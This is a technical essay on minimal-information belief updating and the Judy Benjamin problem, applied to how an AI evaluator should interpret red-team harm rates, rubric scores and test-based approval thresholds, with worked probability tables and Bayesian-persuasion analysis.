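Friedman and Shimony themselves suggested that one could avoid the problem by denying that the higher-order probabilities are well defined. They found this promising but thought it would require a deep analysis of reasonable belief. Jaynes replied that such a probability could not be well defined ("Of course it cannot be") and that the only thing needed was to specify the propositions and the sample space precisely. This fits his view, mentioned earlier, that a claim about a distribution is not an event.

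This reply works better for an unobservable long-run average than for a test result. A benchmark average is an event that evaluators can forecast, and anyone deciding whether to pay for a test presumably has some opinion about what it might show. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* makes the related point that whether the method conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on how someone turns data into a constraint. An evaluator who treats the observed average as an event in a larger space can condition on it. The conflict arises when the evaluator equates that average with the expected value for the next response.

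Jaynes's reply is stronger when a report comes as a complete surprise, because the evaluator may have had no opinion about what it would contain. Gaifman and Vasudevan base their own objection, about rules that can only lower a given probability, on weaker assumptions.

### Inertial updating and Bayesian matches

Some economists have studied the same problem for a person who understands a report but has no model of how it was produced. In *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025), this person considers the distributions the report permits and adopts the one closest to their prior, by some personal measure of distance. A weighted version mixes that distribution with the prior, for people who only partly trust the source.

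There is some evidence that people behave this way. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people in the United States looked at photographs of faces and judged the probability that each person was over 21. They could revise their judgement after seeing an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". The weighted version captured about 91% of the predictable variation in their beliefs, compared with 42% for a flexible variant of Bayes' rule. People who were given details of the AI's accuracy updated in much the same way as those who were not.

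The minimal-information update describes how people update, and it can be a poor way to do it. Someone who is already 80% sure that a person is over 21 satisfies the constraint in "More likely Over 21", so the minimal update changes nothing. But if the AI is right three quarters of the time for both age groups, conditioning on the AI's agreement would raise the probability to 92%.

The f-divergences all give the same update as Jeffrey's rule on a single partition, but they can give different updates when a report compares two events. Suppose the evaluator learns that harmful responses to ordinary requests are at least as common as harmful responses to attacks. Under the prior, these made up 0.8% and 2.0% of all interactions. Minimising relative entropy makes the two equal and lowers total harm from 2.8% to 2.5%, while the chi-squared measure lowers it to 2.3%. Reversed relative entropy, D(P‖Q),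 leaves the total at 2.8%. Dominiak and colleagues consider an axiom under which a comparison of two events, including claims such as "A is at least twice as likely as B", should not affect the probability of anything else. Among the f-divergences, only reversed relative entropy satisfies this axiom. However, it needs a special adjustment to handle evidence that is certain, so an evaluator choosing an f-divergence has to give up one property or the other.

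A minimal update can match a Bayesian one. For a single report, the I-projection (the minimal update under relative entropy) multiplies each prior probability by an exponential weight, whereas conditioning multiplies it by the likelihood of the report. The two agree if the weights are proportional to the likelihoods. For the report that the mean grade is 4.5, the evaluator would have to think that each extra grade of severity in the next response makes the report 1.45 times as likely. Dominiak and colleagues prove that when the likelihoods are known, some linear constraint always makes the minimal update equal the Bayesian posterior. For relative entropy, this constraint sets the expected log-likelihood to its value under that posterior. The evaluator can't use this to find the posterior, because they need the posterior to write the constraint.

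It is harder for updates to match conditioning for every possible report than for just one. For a finite list of reports, Dominiak and colleagues show that updates can do this if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with a positive weight on each report. The condition is sufficient because the weights can serve as the probabilities of the reports.

Whether the minimal-information update agrees with conditioning therefore depends on all the messages the evaluator could have received. If the only possible messages are that the mean grade is 2.5 and that it is 4.5, the update disagrees with conditioning. But the evaluator might also have been able to hear that the next response has a grade from 2 to 5, or that its grade is 3 or 4. If each report of the mean has probability 41.5%, and these two other messages have probabilities of 13.8% and 3.2% respectively, the posteriors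 average to one sixth for every grade and the update agrees with conditioning. Shimony's theorem does not apply here because two of the messages are not about the mean.

This only helps an evaluator who believes in that particular list, and the sender would need to know something about a response that does not exist yet. Dominiak and colleagues call their finding an "anything goes" result because almost any update rule has a Bayesian representation under some choice of messages and probabilities. Such a representation, like the bell that could reproduce any Jeffrey update, can justify a rule only if the evaluator knows which reports could have arrived and how likely each was.

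## Tests whose results can move a belief in only one direction

Minimal-information updates can violate the averaging property for mean severity grades. They also violate it for the harm rate among attacks, the figure that red teams report most often. Whether that rate is good or bad, the update lowers the estimate of how common attacks are.

### The lost soldier and the red team

The problem comes from van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), which bases it on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her patrol get lost during war games. Half of the area belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army, and each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Just before her radio fails, an officer on her own side tells her that he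 doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area.

Most people think Judy should still give Blue territory a probability of 1/2, because the message seems to have no bearing on it. The I-projection gives 0.533. If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, it would give 0.58, and the value approaches 2/3 as his figure approaches 1. A message favouring the Second Company area would also have made Blue more probable. Only a figure of exactly 1/2, which Judy already believed, would have left Blue's probability unchanged.

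An evaluator who hears from a red team is in the same position. Attacks correspond to Red territory, and harmful responses correspond to the Headquarters area. The prior probabilities are P(attack) = 0.20 and P(harm given attack) = 0.10. The table shows the I-projection for several reported rates, and the total harm if the evaluator instead keeps attacks at 20% of traffic.

| Reported harm rate under attack | New P(attack) | New P(harm) | P(harm) with attacks kept at 20% |
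|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.184 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.192 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% (as in the prior) | 0.200 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 0.155 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 0.060 | 5.8% | 16.8% |
| 100% | 0.024 | 3.4% | 20.8% |

The error is too small to matter much when results are good, but it is serious when they are bad and grows as they get worse. The forecast of total harm peaks at about 7.4%, when the red team reports that slightly more than half of attacks succeed, and falls at higher reported rates. An evaluator who hears that 80% of attacks succeed therefore expects less harm than one who hears 40%.

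### Why the update makes attacks rarer

Let a be the prior probability of an attack and t the new one. Let K be the relative entropy of the new distribution of responses to attacks from the old one. For a report of 40%,

K = 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.10) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.90) = 0.311.

The red team reported nothing about ordinary requests, so their harm rate stays at 1%. Splitting relative entropy into a part between cells and a part within cells, as for Jeffrey's rule, gives

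D(Q‖P) = t × ln(t/a) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − a)) + t × K.

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

ln(t/(1 − t)) − ln(a/(1 − a)) + K = 0,

and therefore

t/(1 − t) = a/(1 − a) × e^(−K).

The update multiplies the odds of an attack by e^(−K). Here that factor is 0.733, so the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.183 and the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.155. For a report of 2%, K is 0.051 and the factor is 0.950. K is positive for every report that differs from the prior, so every such report lowers the probability of an attack.

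Teddy Seidenfeld proved the general result in 1987. If the prior leaves open whether an event A occurs, and whether an event B occurs if A does, then projecting onto a new value of P(B given A) lowers P(A) unless the new value equals the old one. Seidenfeld proved this first for uniform priors, then for priors with rational values by splitting cases into equal parts, and finally for all priors by taking limits.

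Gaifman and Vasudevan give a different proof, which explains the effect through relative entropy, a measure of how far the new beliefs are from the old ones. Correcting the harm rate under attack adds K times the probability of an attack, so the correction adds less if attacks are rarer. With attacks at 20%, moving the harm rate to 40% adds 0.0622. Lowering attacks to 15.5% adds 0.0068 but reduces the correction's contribution by 0.0141, so the total falls to 0.0550. Some reduction in attacks always lowers the total, because a very small step away from 20% adds much less than it removes from the correction.

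The proof uses only general properties of these measures, so it also applies to some others. For instance, minimising the chi-squared measure after a report of 40% lowers the probability of an attack from 20% to 11.1%. Reversed relative entropy, D(P‖Q), avoids the effect because it weights the correction by the old probability of an attack. Lowering the new probability then doesn't reduce the divergence, so the probability of an attack stays at 20%.

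Repeated tests make the problem worse. Suppose one red team reports a 40% harm rate under attack and a later one, after a patch, reports 10% again. If the evaluator projects the current table each time, the harm rates under attack and on ordinary requests return to their original values, but the probability of an attack falls to 0.127 and total harm falls from 2.8% to 2.1%. Another cycle would take the probability of an attack below 0.08. The lemma that let the evaluator replace old monitoring totals with corrected ones doesn't apply here, because it requires two reports to give different averages of the same score, and the constraints for the 40% and 10% rates score the cases differently.

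### Deceptive update rules

Gaifman and Vasudevan call an update rule *deceptive*, for a given prior and family of possible reports, if some event loses probability under every report that changes the prior. The term describes the rule, not deception by an AI system. The opposite event gains probability under each of those reports, so here they all shift probability towards ordinary requests.

They argue that nobody can coherently use such a rule to revise their beliefs, and illustrate this with two bets:

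1. Before the red team reports, the evaluator gives an attack a probability of 0.20. A $1 stake on "the next message is an attack", with a profit of $4 if it is, therefore seems fair.
2. After the report, the evaluator stakes $4 against an attack at whatever odds the new probability makes fair. If the red team reported 40%, the profit on this bet is 73 cents.

If the next message is an attack, the evaluator wins $4 and loses $4. If it is an ordinary request, the evaluator loses $1 and wins 73 cents, a net loss of 27 cents. That loss would be 5 cents after a report of 2%, and zero after a report of 10%. The evaluator never makes a net gain, and loses money whenever the next message is ordinary and the report is a surprise.

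The argument also works without money. Suppose the red team's result is in a sealed envelope, and the evaluator knows that opening it will either lower their probability of an attack or leave it unchanged. If they think a drop is a real possibility, their probability should already be below 0.20. If they don't, they have no reason to open the envelope.

This argument only requires the evaluator to know how the rule behaves and to admit that the result might surprise them. They don't need a probability for each possible result. Deceptiveness is therefore a more serious fault than a lack of higher-order support. It always implies that lack, but the lack can also occur without deceptiveness.

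Some philosophers distrust arguments that combine bets made at different times, since a person might learn something else in between. Gaifman and Vasudevan reply that the person should at least identify this extra information before departing from the rule. They also construct a version of the argument in which the person places every bet in advance, and some bets are called off depending on the result.

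A person could escape both versions by refusing to think ahead about how the result will change their belief. That might be excusable when a report arrives unexpectedly, but it is harder to excuse in an evaluator who commissions a red team, because they know in advance what kind of number they will get.

Choosing a distribution afresh, as Jaynes proposed, doesn't remove the effect either. In another of Gaifman and Vasudevan's examples, someone with no opinion yet is about to draw a fruit from a bag of apples and pears, and will first learn what share of the apples is expensive. If they plan to choose the distribution closest to uniform that fits this figure, they can tell before learning it that they will not consider an apple more likely than a pear, and will probably consider a pear more likely. This contradicts no earlier belief, since they had none, but it is strange to infer it just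 from knowing that somebody has counted the expensive apples.

### Reports of a mean score

Updates on a mean score are deceptive for some scales and not for others. On a severity scale from 1 to 6 with a uniform prior, grades 2 to 5 have a combined probability of 0.667. The I-projection lowers this to 0.650 if the reported mean is 4.0, to 0.598 if it is 4.5, and to 0.501 if it is 5.0. Means of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 have the same respective effects. The evaluator can therefore predict, before measuring the mean, that grades 1 and 6 will together become more probable unless the mean is exactly 3.5.

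Gaifman and Vasudevan prove a necessary condition for this to happen under a uniform prior. An event can lose probability under every surprising report only if the average score within the event equals the average over all cases. When the reported mean is close to the prior mean, the projection multiplies the probability of a case with score x by roughly

1 + θ × (x − prior mean).

If an event's average is above the prior mean, the event gains probability when θ is positive and loses it when θ is negative. Reports slightly above and slightly below the prior mean then move its probability in opposite directions. This can fail only if the event has the same average as the whole list.

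They also prove that an event always loses probability if it has the right average, leaves out at least one case, and contains every case whose score lies between two limits. This is because exponential weights curve upwards when plotted against the score, so the cases outside the interval have a higher average weight than the cases inside it. Grades 2 to 5 qualify, as do grades 3 and 4, since each set averages 3.5 and has no gaps.

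Whether a scale has this problem depends on how its grades are numbered. If the worst grade were 10 instead of 6, the scores would average 25/6, and no smaller group of grades has that average. The update would not be deceptive, although Shimony's theorem would still rule out higher-order support. A scale with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 does have the problem, although Gaifman and Vasudevan give it as an example of one that doesn't. Grades 2, 4 and 5 average 11/3, as do all six grades together, and working through the weights shows that these three always lose probability. These grades are not consecutive, so the sufficient condition doesn't cover every deceptive case.

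The reasoning behind the necessary condition also works for non-uniform priors. In the original table, with its severity scores of 5, 1 and 0, the whole table is the only event with an average severity of 0.108. Reports of mean severity therefore aren't deceptive for this evaluator, but reports of an attack success rate are.

### Should the probability of an attack change at all?

Peter Williams, a defender of minimal-information updating, pointed out to van Fraassen that the most extreme message seems to support the projection. If the officer had said that Judy was certain to be in the Headquarters area if she was in Red territory, he would have ruled out the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on this raises Blue from 1/2 to 2/3, the value that the projection approaches as the reported probability approaches 1. Likewise, if no attack ever gets a harmful response, the evaluator can exclude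 "attack, harmful response", and conditioning gives P(attack) = 0.180/0.980 = 0.184. A rule that kept P(attack) at 20% for every reported rate of harmful responses would give a different answer from conditioning when the rate is zero. If the rule made an exception for zero, P(attack) would jump from 20% to 18.4% there.

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, answer this by conditioning in a larger space. They suppose that the officer has a probability distribution over the four areas, that Judy initially considers all such distributions equally likely, and that her own probabilities are the averages of his possible ones. She then conditions on the figure he reports, within a small margin of error. Her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever figure he reports, even one that is almost 1.

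The disagreement with conditioning disappears because the two messages contain different information. The officer might give the Red Second Company area almost no probability because he thinks Judy is in Blue territory, so learning this would be evidence for Blue. Learning how he divides Red territory between its two parts would not be evidence for Blue. Similarly, if the evaluator learns that the next interaction is not a harmful response to an attack, that is some evidence that it is not an attack. Learning that attacks never succeed is not evidence of this, because it is a fact about the system that would be true however many attacks there were.

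Grove and Halpern acknowledge that their assumptions are open to challenge. There is no single uniform distribution over the officer's possible beliefs, because a distribution that is uniform over some probabilities is not uniform over their squares. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, objects that their choice of distribution makes the officer more than 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001. Yet an officer with good evidence that Judy was in Red territory would give Blue a very low probability. McCutcheon adds that it isn't obvious how to extend their method to someone whose prior is not uniform.

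These objections matter less for a red team, because the evaluator only needs to treat the share of messages that are attacks and the success rate of attacks as independent, and doesn't need a uniform distribution. The share and the success rate can each have their own Beta distribution if necessary. Learning the success rate then leaves the expected share at 0.20, and a reported success rate of 40% gives total harm of 8.8%. Independence is a reasonable starting point because the red team sends its own attacks, so its success rate doesn't depend on how often real users attack.

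The evaluator might instead think the two are linked, for example because people attack a system more often once they know it is vulnerable. A report of 40% should then raise the probability of an attack, and a report of 2% should lower it. If the link ran the other way, the 40% report should lower the probability and the 2% report should raise it. No opinion about the link could justify lowering the probability whichever figure is reported, as the projection does.

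McCutcheon thinks that Judy's answer in the extreme case should lie between 1/2 and 2/3, because it also depends on what the officer would have said in other circumstances. If the officer would have told her that he had ruled out Blue, the fact that he didn't is evidence for Blue. But if evidence has eliminated one area and could have eliminated either of the others, the probabilities of the two that remain should move closer together, which counts against the full rise to 2/3. McCutcheon still rejects the minimal-information update, because Judy could foresee which way it would move her belief.

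### Jeffrey's rule with one more input

In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn argue that Judy can use Jeffrey's rule and doesn't need a new one. If she judges the message irrelevant to whether she is in Red territory, she can include that judgement in the update. She then has new probabilities for a complete partition (1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company) and can apply Jeffrey's rule to update her other beliefs. They show that minimising reversed relative entropy gives the same answer.

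Learning a conditional should sometimes change the probability of its condition. In one of Douven and Romeijn's examples, Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry was the robber, he was the killer, she reasonably becomes less confident that he was the robber. Douven and Romeijn accept that choosing the right rule for each case may be a matter of skill.

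McCutcheon objects that the result depends on the wording of the message. "No attack gets a harmful response" and "no harmful response comes from an attack" rule out the same case. Given the first wording, an evaluator who keeps the probability of an attack fixed at 20% lowers the total probability of harm to 0.8%. Given the second, an evaluator who keeps the total probability of harm fixed at 2.8% attributes all of it to ordinary requests and lowers the probability of an attack to 18%.

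This is a good reason not to choose a rule from the wording alone, but an evaluator usually knows how the testers got their result. A red team starts with attacks and counts harmful responses, so its result is not evidence about how common attacks are. If an incident team instead started with harmful responses and traced their causes, its result would not be evidence about how common harm is, and the second update would be correct.

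Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, take a middle position. When the reported conditional probability is exactly 1, they recommend ordinary conditioning and argue that the condition should become less probable, because the evidence has ruled out one of the ways it could be true. For other values, they recommend reversed relative entropy. An evaluator following both recommendations would keep the probability of an attack at 20% if the reported success rate were one in a million, but lower it to 18.4% if the rate were zero. Grove and Halpern's distinction avoids this jump.

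Eva and colleagues also discuss a case where the condition should become more probable. Harry doubts that Sue passed her exam. He sees her buying a ski outfit, then hears that her father will take her skiing if she passed, and now thinks it more likely that she passed. Eva and colleagues show that conditioning gives this result if Harry also conditions on the outfit. Likewise, an evaluator who has seen an increase in suspicious traffic should treat it as separate evidence about the attack share, and not expect the red team's figure to account for it.

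### Two defences of the projection

One defence of the projection divides the map into many small squares of equal size and considers every set of squares that contains three times as many from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. If all such sets are equally likely, the average share of squares in Blue territory is about 0.551 for a very fine grid, and it approaches 2/3 as the ratio of Headquarters to Second Company squares grows. The count supports the direction of the projection but doesn't reproduce its value of 0.533.

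The result follows because the required ratio limits how much Red territory a set can contain. A set that includes every Red Headquarters square, for example, can include at most a third of the Red Second Company squares. But Judy has no reason to treat all the possible sets as equally likely. A red team's success rate does not similarly limit the number of attacks, because attacks could make up any share of traffic whether the rate is above or below 10%.

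Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, gives a more sympathetic account of the rule he and Gaifman had criticised. On this view, Judy charitably assumes that the officer's message leaves out no relevant information. This fits an observation in the earlier paper that a figure about apples matters less when there are fewer apples in the bag. If the officer's message is complete without mentioning Blue territory, Judy may infer that its contents are not very surprising, and they are less surprising if she is probably not in Red territory. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, disputes this interpretation and gives an example that favours reversed relative entropy.

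Even if Vasudevan is right about what the rule assumes, the assumption is false for a red team. Its report omits what share of real traffic is attacks because the exercise didn't measure it, and the total harm rate depends heavily on that share.

### Adding the attack share as a constraint

The simplest repair is to give the update both constraints, P(harm given attack) = 0.40 and P(attack) = 0.20. Together they fix the three cells that Jeffrey's rule needed for this report, so the two methods give the same table:

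| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| Ordinary request | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| Total | 0.088 | 0.912 | 1.000 |

The update is no longer deceptive, because rates above 10% raise the probability of harm and rates below 10% lower it. Each percentage point in the reported rate moves 0.002 of probability from "attack, safe response" to "attack, harmful response", and the row for ordinary requests stays the same. The averaging property therefore holds if the evaluator expected a rate of 10% on average before the test.

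If monitoring shows that attacks are 30% of traffic, the second constraint should be 0.30, which gives total harm of 12.7%. The evaluator can use this repair without knowing the long-run share. An evaluator who thinks the share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, with an average of 20%, still gives the next message a 0.20 probability of being an attack. A test that is irrelevant to the share gives no reason to change that probability.

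Replacing the exact value with a range is much less effective. If the evaluator requires only that P(attack) lie between 0.15 and 0.30, the projection still moves it to 0.155, because that value is within the range. A range from 0.18 to 0.25 stops the fall at 0.18 and gives total harm of 8.0%. Whenever the range has any effect, the projection lands on the lower limit, even if the evaluator thinks the middle is more likely.

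The extra constraint also has to match what the red team tested. Suppose role-play attacks make up a quarter of all attacks, or 5% of messages, and the 40% rate applies only to them. If the evaluator fixes only the total share of attacks, at 20%, the projection lowers the share of role-play attacks from 5% to 3.9% and raises the share of other attacks. To prevent this, the evaluator has to fix the role-play share at 5%.

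## How an updater can steer its own belief by choosing the tests

An evaluator who hasn't fixed the share of attacks can also test ordinary requests, the other row of the table. A red team's result can only lower the probability of an attack. By the same reasoning, a measured harm rate on ordinary requests can only lower the probability of an ordinary request, so it can only raise the probability of an attack. The evaluator can therefore choose which way that probability moves by choosing which test to run.

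### Two tests that push in opposite directions

If a test of ordinary requests finds a harm rate of 3% instead of the expected 1%, the relative entropy within that row is

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132.

The I-projection multiplies the odds of an ordinary request by e^(−0.0132). The odds of an attack therefore rise from 0.250 to 0.253, and its probability rises from 0.200 to 0.202. Other results have the same kind of effect:

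| Reported harm rate on ordinary requests | New P(attack) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.202 |
| 1% (as in the prior) | 0.200 |
| 3% | 0.202 |
| 10% | 0.224 |
| 20% | 0.277 |

Gaifman and Vasudevan call an update rule *shifty* if one family of reports can only lower the probability of some event and another family can only raise it. The two families must both concern conditional probabilities or both concern expected values. Seidenfeld's theorem applies to each row of the table, so the minimal-information update is shifty for every prior that gives all four cases a positive probability.

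If company policy requires an extra filter whenever the probability of an attack is 0.20 or more, an evaluator who doesn't want to pay for the filter can commission a red team. The probability will then fall below 0.20 unless the result is exactly 10%. A colleague who wants the filter can test ordinary requests instead. Neither needs private information about the system, and both can publish everything they did.

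This makes it hard to treat the new number as a belief. After a red team reports 40%, the evaluator gives an attack a probability of 0.155, but knows that testing ordinary requests would have left it at 0.20 or higher, whatever the result. It is normal for different tests to lead to different beliefs, but odd to know before either test that the two beliefs will lie on opposite sides of the present one. Gaifman and Vasudevan add that even classical statisticians, who don't treat the hypothesis they adopt as a degree of belief, would regard this much freedom as a serious defect.

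If the evaluator runs both tests, the direction in which the probability of an attack moves depends on which row has the larger relative entropy, which the evaluator can't know in advance. With results of 40% for attacks and 3% for ordinary requests, projecting onto both constraints gives P(attack) = 0.157. This change is still unjustified, because neither test measured how common attacks are in the traffic.

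### Relabelling a die

The same thing can happen with reports of an average. Gaifman and Vasudevan give the example of a six-sided die and someone who starts from equal probabilities for the faces. As with the severity grades earlier, a report of the mean can only lower the combined probability of faces 2 to 5, which starts at 0.667. Now relabel the faces by adding 3 to each number, and subtracting 6 if the total is more than 6:

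| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Faces 1 and 6 now have the two middle labels, so together they lose probability to faces 2 to 5 whenever the reported mean differs from 3.5. The combined probability of faces 2 to 5 falls to 0.598 if the mean face number is 4.5, but rises to 0.720 if the mean new label is 4.5.

The new labels have to run from 1 to 6. If they were ordinary remainders after division by 6, which run from 0 to 5, face 3 would be labelled 0 and the average label would be 2.5. The labels of faces 1 and 6 would still average 3.5 rather than 2.5, so some reports would raise the probability of those faces and others would lower it.

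According to Gaifman and Vasudevan, if an event contains at least two of the equally likely outcomes and leaves out at least two, there is one scale on which a report of the mean can only lower the event's probability and another on which it can only raise it. An evaluator might have six equally likely kinds of harmful response and two rubrics, one ranking them by severity and the other by how hard they are to detect. If the least and most severe kinds have the two middle ranks for detection, the choice of rubric determines which way the combined probability of the other four kinds can move. A report of the mean severity can only lower it, and a report of the mean difficulty can only raise it.

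### When one quantity has a better claim

Gaifman and Vasudevan think shiftiness is an objection only when the choice between the quantities is arbitrary. Jaynes had a physical reason, described earlier, to use the number of spots on a die. The relabelled numbers have no such connection to how the die falls. Another example is an urn picked at random from a large collection in which every urn has the same average for some score. Someone who knows this has good reason to use that average as the constraint.

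However, this defence works only for choosing a first distribution, not for updating one. Before anyone reported a mean, Jaynes's knowledge of how people make dice implied that faces 2 to 5 have a combined probability of at most 2/3. As with the red team's sealed envelope, someone who knew this and thought a surprising mean was really possible should already have given those faces a combined probability below 2/3. Privileging one quantity removes the choice between two directions, but the update is still deceptive.

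An AI evaluator will sometimes have grounds of this kind. One case, discussed earlier, is the average reward of a model trained with a relative-entropy penalty. Similarly, if a supplier assembled test sets at random, subject only to a fixed average difficulty, the evaluator could sensibly use that average to guess what a set contains.

A quantity's importance to a decision is a weaker reason. Gaifman and Vasudevan accept that someone with a limited budget should buy the information that matters most to them, but they warn against treating every probability in the resulting distribution as a belief. An evaluator who cares most about attacks has good reason to pay for a red team and use its 40% figure, but no reason to accept the 0.155 that the projection produces along with it.

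Neither harm rate in the table's two rows is a better basis for deciding how common attacks are. The remedy is again to fix P(attack) at 0.20. A 3% harm rate on ordinary requests then raises total harm to 4.4%, and the choice between the tests does not affect the probability of an attack.

### What the choice of test can do under conditioning

An evaluator who updates by conditioning has much less control. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that a system is acceptable and can choose between tests that acceptable and unacceptable systems pass at different rates. The expected confidence after any of these tests is still 80%, by the averaging property.

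Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that a system is acceptable. An easy test might pass 99% of acceptable systems and 90% of unacceptable ones. The system would have a 97% chance of passing, but a pass would raise the evaluator's confidence only to 81.5%, while a fail would lower it to 28.6%. A hard test might pass 40% of acceptable systems and 2% of unacceptable ones. The system would probably fail, which would lower the evaluator's confidence a little, but a pass would raise it a lot.

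Although the choice can't move the average, it can affect decisions. Suppose the evaluator will approve the system if their confidence reaches 0.95, and let q be the probability that a test takes them there. The results that reach 0.95 contribute at least 0.95 × q to the expected confidence, and the other results contribute at least zero. The total has to be 0.80, so

0.95 × q ≤ 0.80, and q ≤ 0.80/0.95 = 0.842.

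To attain this bound, a test must waste nothing. Each result that leads to approval should leave the confidence at exactly 0.95, because anything higher uses up probability that could have produced more approvals. Each of the other results should leave it at zero, so acceptable systems must always pass. If unacceptable systems pass with probability x, the confidence after a pass is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × x).

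Setting this equal to 0.95 gives x = 4/19, or about 21%.

| Test | Chance of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail | Chance of reaching 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.972 | 0.815 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.324 | 0.988 | 0.710 | 0.324 |
| Perfectly accurate | 0.800 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Designed for the threshold | 0.842 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.842 |

An evaluator could get very close to the highest possible chance of approval just by choosing the test's length. Suppose that acceptable systems never respond harmfully to a certain kind of prompt, that unacceptable ones do so 1% of the time, and that a system passes if every response is safe. Passing a test of 100 prompts would raise the evaluator's confidence to only 0.916. Passing 155 would leave it just short of the 0.95 needed for approval, and passing 156 would be enough to reach it. The 156-prompt test gives a 0.842 chance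 of approval, compared with 0.801 for a test of 500 prompts.

The evaluator's belief after a system passes the 156-prompt test is correct, since about 95% of systems that pass are acceptable. But 21% of unacceptable systems pass this test, while only 0.7% would pass the longer one. Someone who wants the system approved therefore has a reason to stop at 156 prompts, even if more are free.

The bound also applies to an evaluator who tests until their confidence reaches 0.95. The whole procedure, including the stopping rule, is one large test, so the averaging property holds for it too. The chance of ever reaching 0.95 is at most 0.842, however long the testing continues, provided the evaluator updates on every result.

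Some stopping rules give less control over beliefs than they seem to. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and who tosses it until heads are ahead of tails. Heads are certain to get ahead eventually, but the result may not be evidence of bias. If the biased coin would land heads 60% of the time, a single toss that lands heads favours bias by 1.2 to 1. A lead of 50 heads to 49 tails favours a fair coin by about 6 to 1, because a biased coin would probably have got further ahead by then. The result favours a fair coin whenever heads take 11 or more tosses to get ahead. Similarly, if a developer compares a new model with an old one until the new one has won more comparisons than it has lost, a narrow lead after many comparisons can be evidence that the new model is no better.

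### The persuasion model

The threshold calculation is an instance of a model from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses a test and a receiver who sees the result, updates by conditioning and then acts. The receiver knows which test the sender chose and why.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The judge initially thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results honestly. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of innocent ones. It leads to a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge understands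 what the prosecutor is doing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the averaging property is the only limit on the sender. For any list of posteriors that average to the prior, some test will produce them. To build it, take the posterior probability of a state after a given result, multiply by the overall probability of that result, and divide by the state's prior probability. This gives the chance of the result in that state. In the approval example, an unacceptable system should therefore pass with probability

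0.05 × 0.842 / 0.20 = 0.21,

which is the value found above.

The sender gains most from choosing the test when the threshold is low. With prior p and a higher threshold t, the best test gets the sender's preferred decision with probability p/t, compared with p for a perfectly accurate test. The prosecutor can double the conviction rate, but someone seeking approval raises their chance by only 4.2 percentage points when the threshold is 0.95, and by 0.8 when it is 0.99. If the evaluator's confidence is already above the threshold, the sender does best by running no informative test, since a bad result could only prevent approval. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection against a biased choice of test, but it doesn't ensure thorough testing.

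The model assumes that the sender reports the result honestly, as when medical researchers register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the sender can hide results but not falsify them, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran. They also show that the sender can't gain more in any other communication game they consider, so the 0.842 limit also applies when the sender can't commit to honesty. All of this assumes that the receiver interprets the result correctly, which is harder for an evaluator who doesn't know how someone chose the test or what that person knew beforehand.

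### Can an inquiry favour its own conclusion?

Philosophers have debated whether a rational person can set up an inquiry to favour a conclusion they would like to believe. Derek Parfit thought they could, and suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

Salow argues that this wouldn't work for anyone who keeps the plan in mind. A reader who knows that a book is one-sided already expects it to contain strong arguments for that side. They should move towards that side only if the arguments are better than expected, and away from it if they are worse. Likewise, a pass on the easy test above is so likely that it means little. One-sided reading may still make people more convinced, but then they are failing to allow for what they know about the book.

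To steer their own belief successfully, a person would need what Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* calls a *no-lose investigation*. The person starts with no justification for believing a claim, and knows that the investigation will not justify believing the opposite but will justify believing the claim if it is true. For example, a king wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and convincing false stories if he isn't. If true stories can justify the king's belief, he might become justified in believing that the jester is a ladies' man, with no risk of becoming justified in believing the opposite, which seems absurd.

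Jonathan Vogel's earlier example of a driver and a fuel gauge has the same structure. The driver doesn't know whether the gauge works, but believes its reading and concludes from this that the gauge was right. An evaluator would make this mistake by accepting an automated scorer's labels and then measuring the scorer's accuracy against those same labels, which would give 100%.

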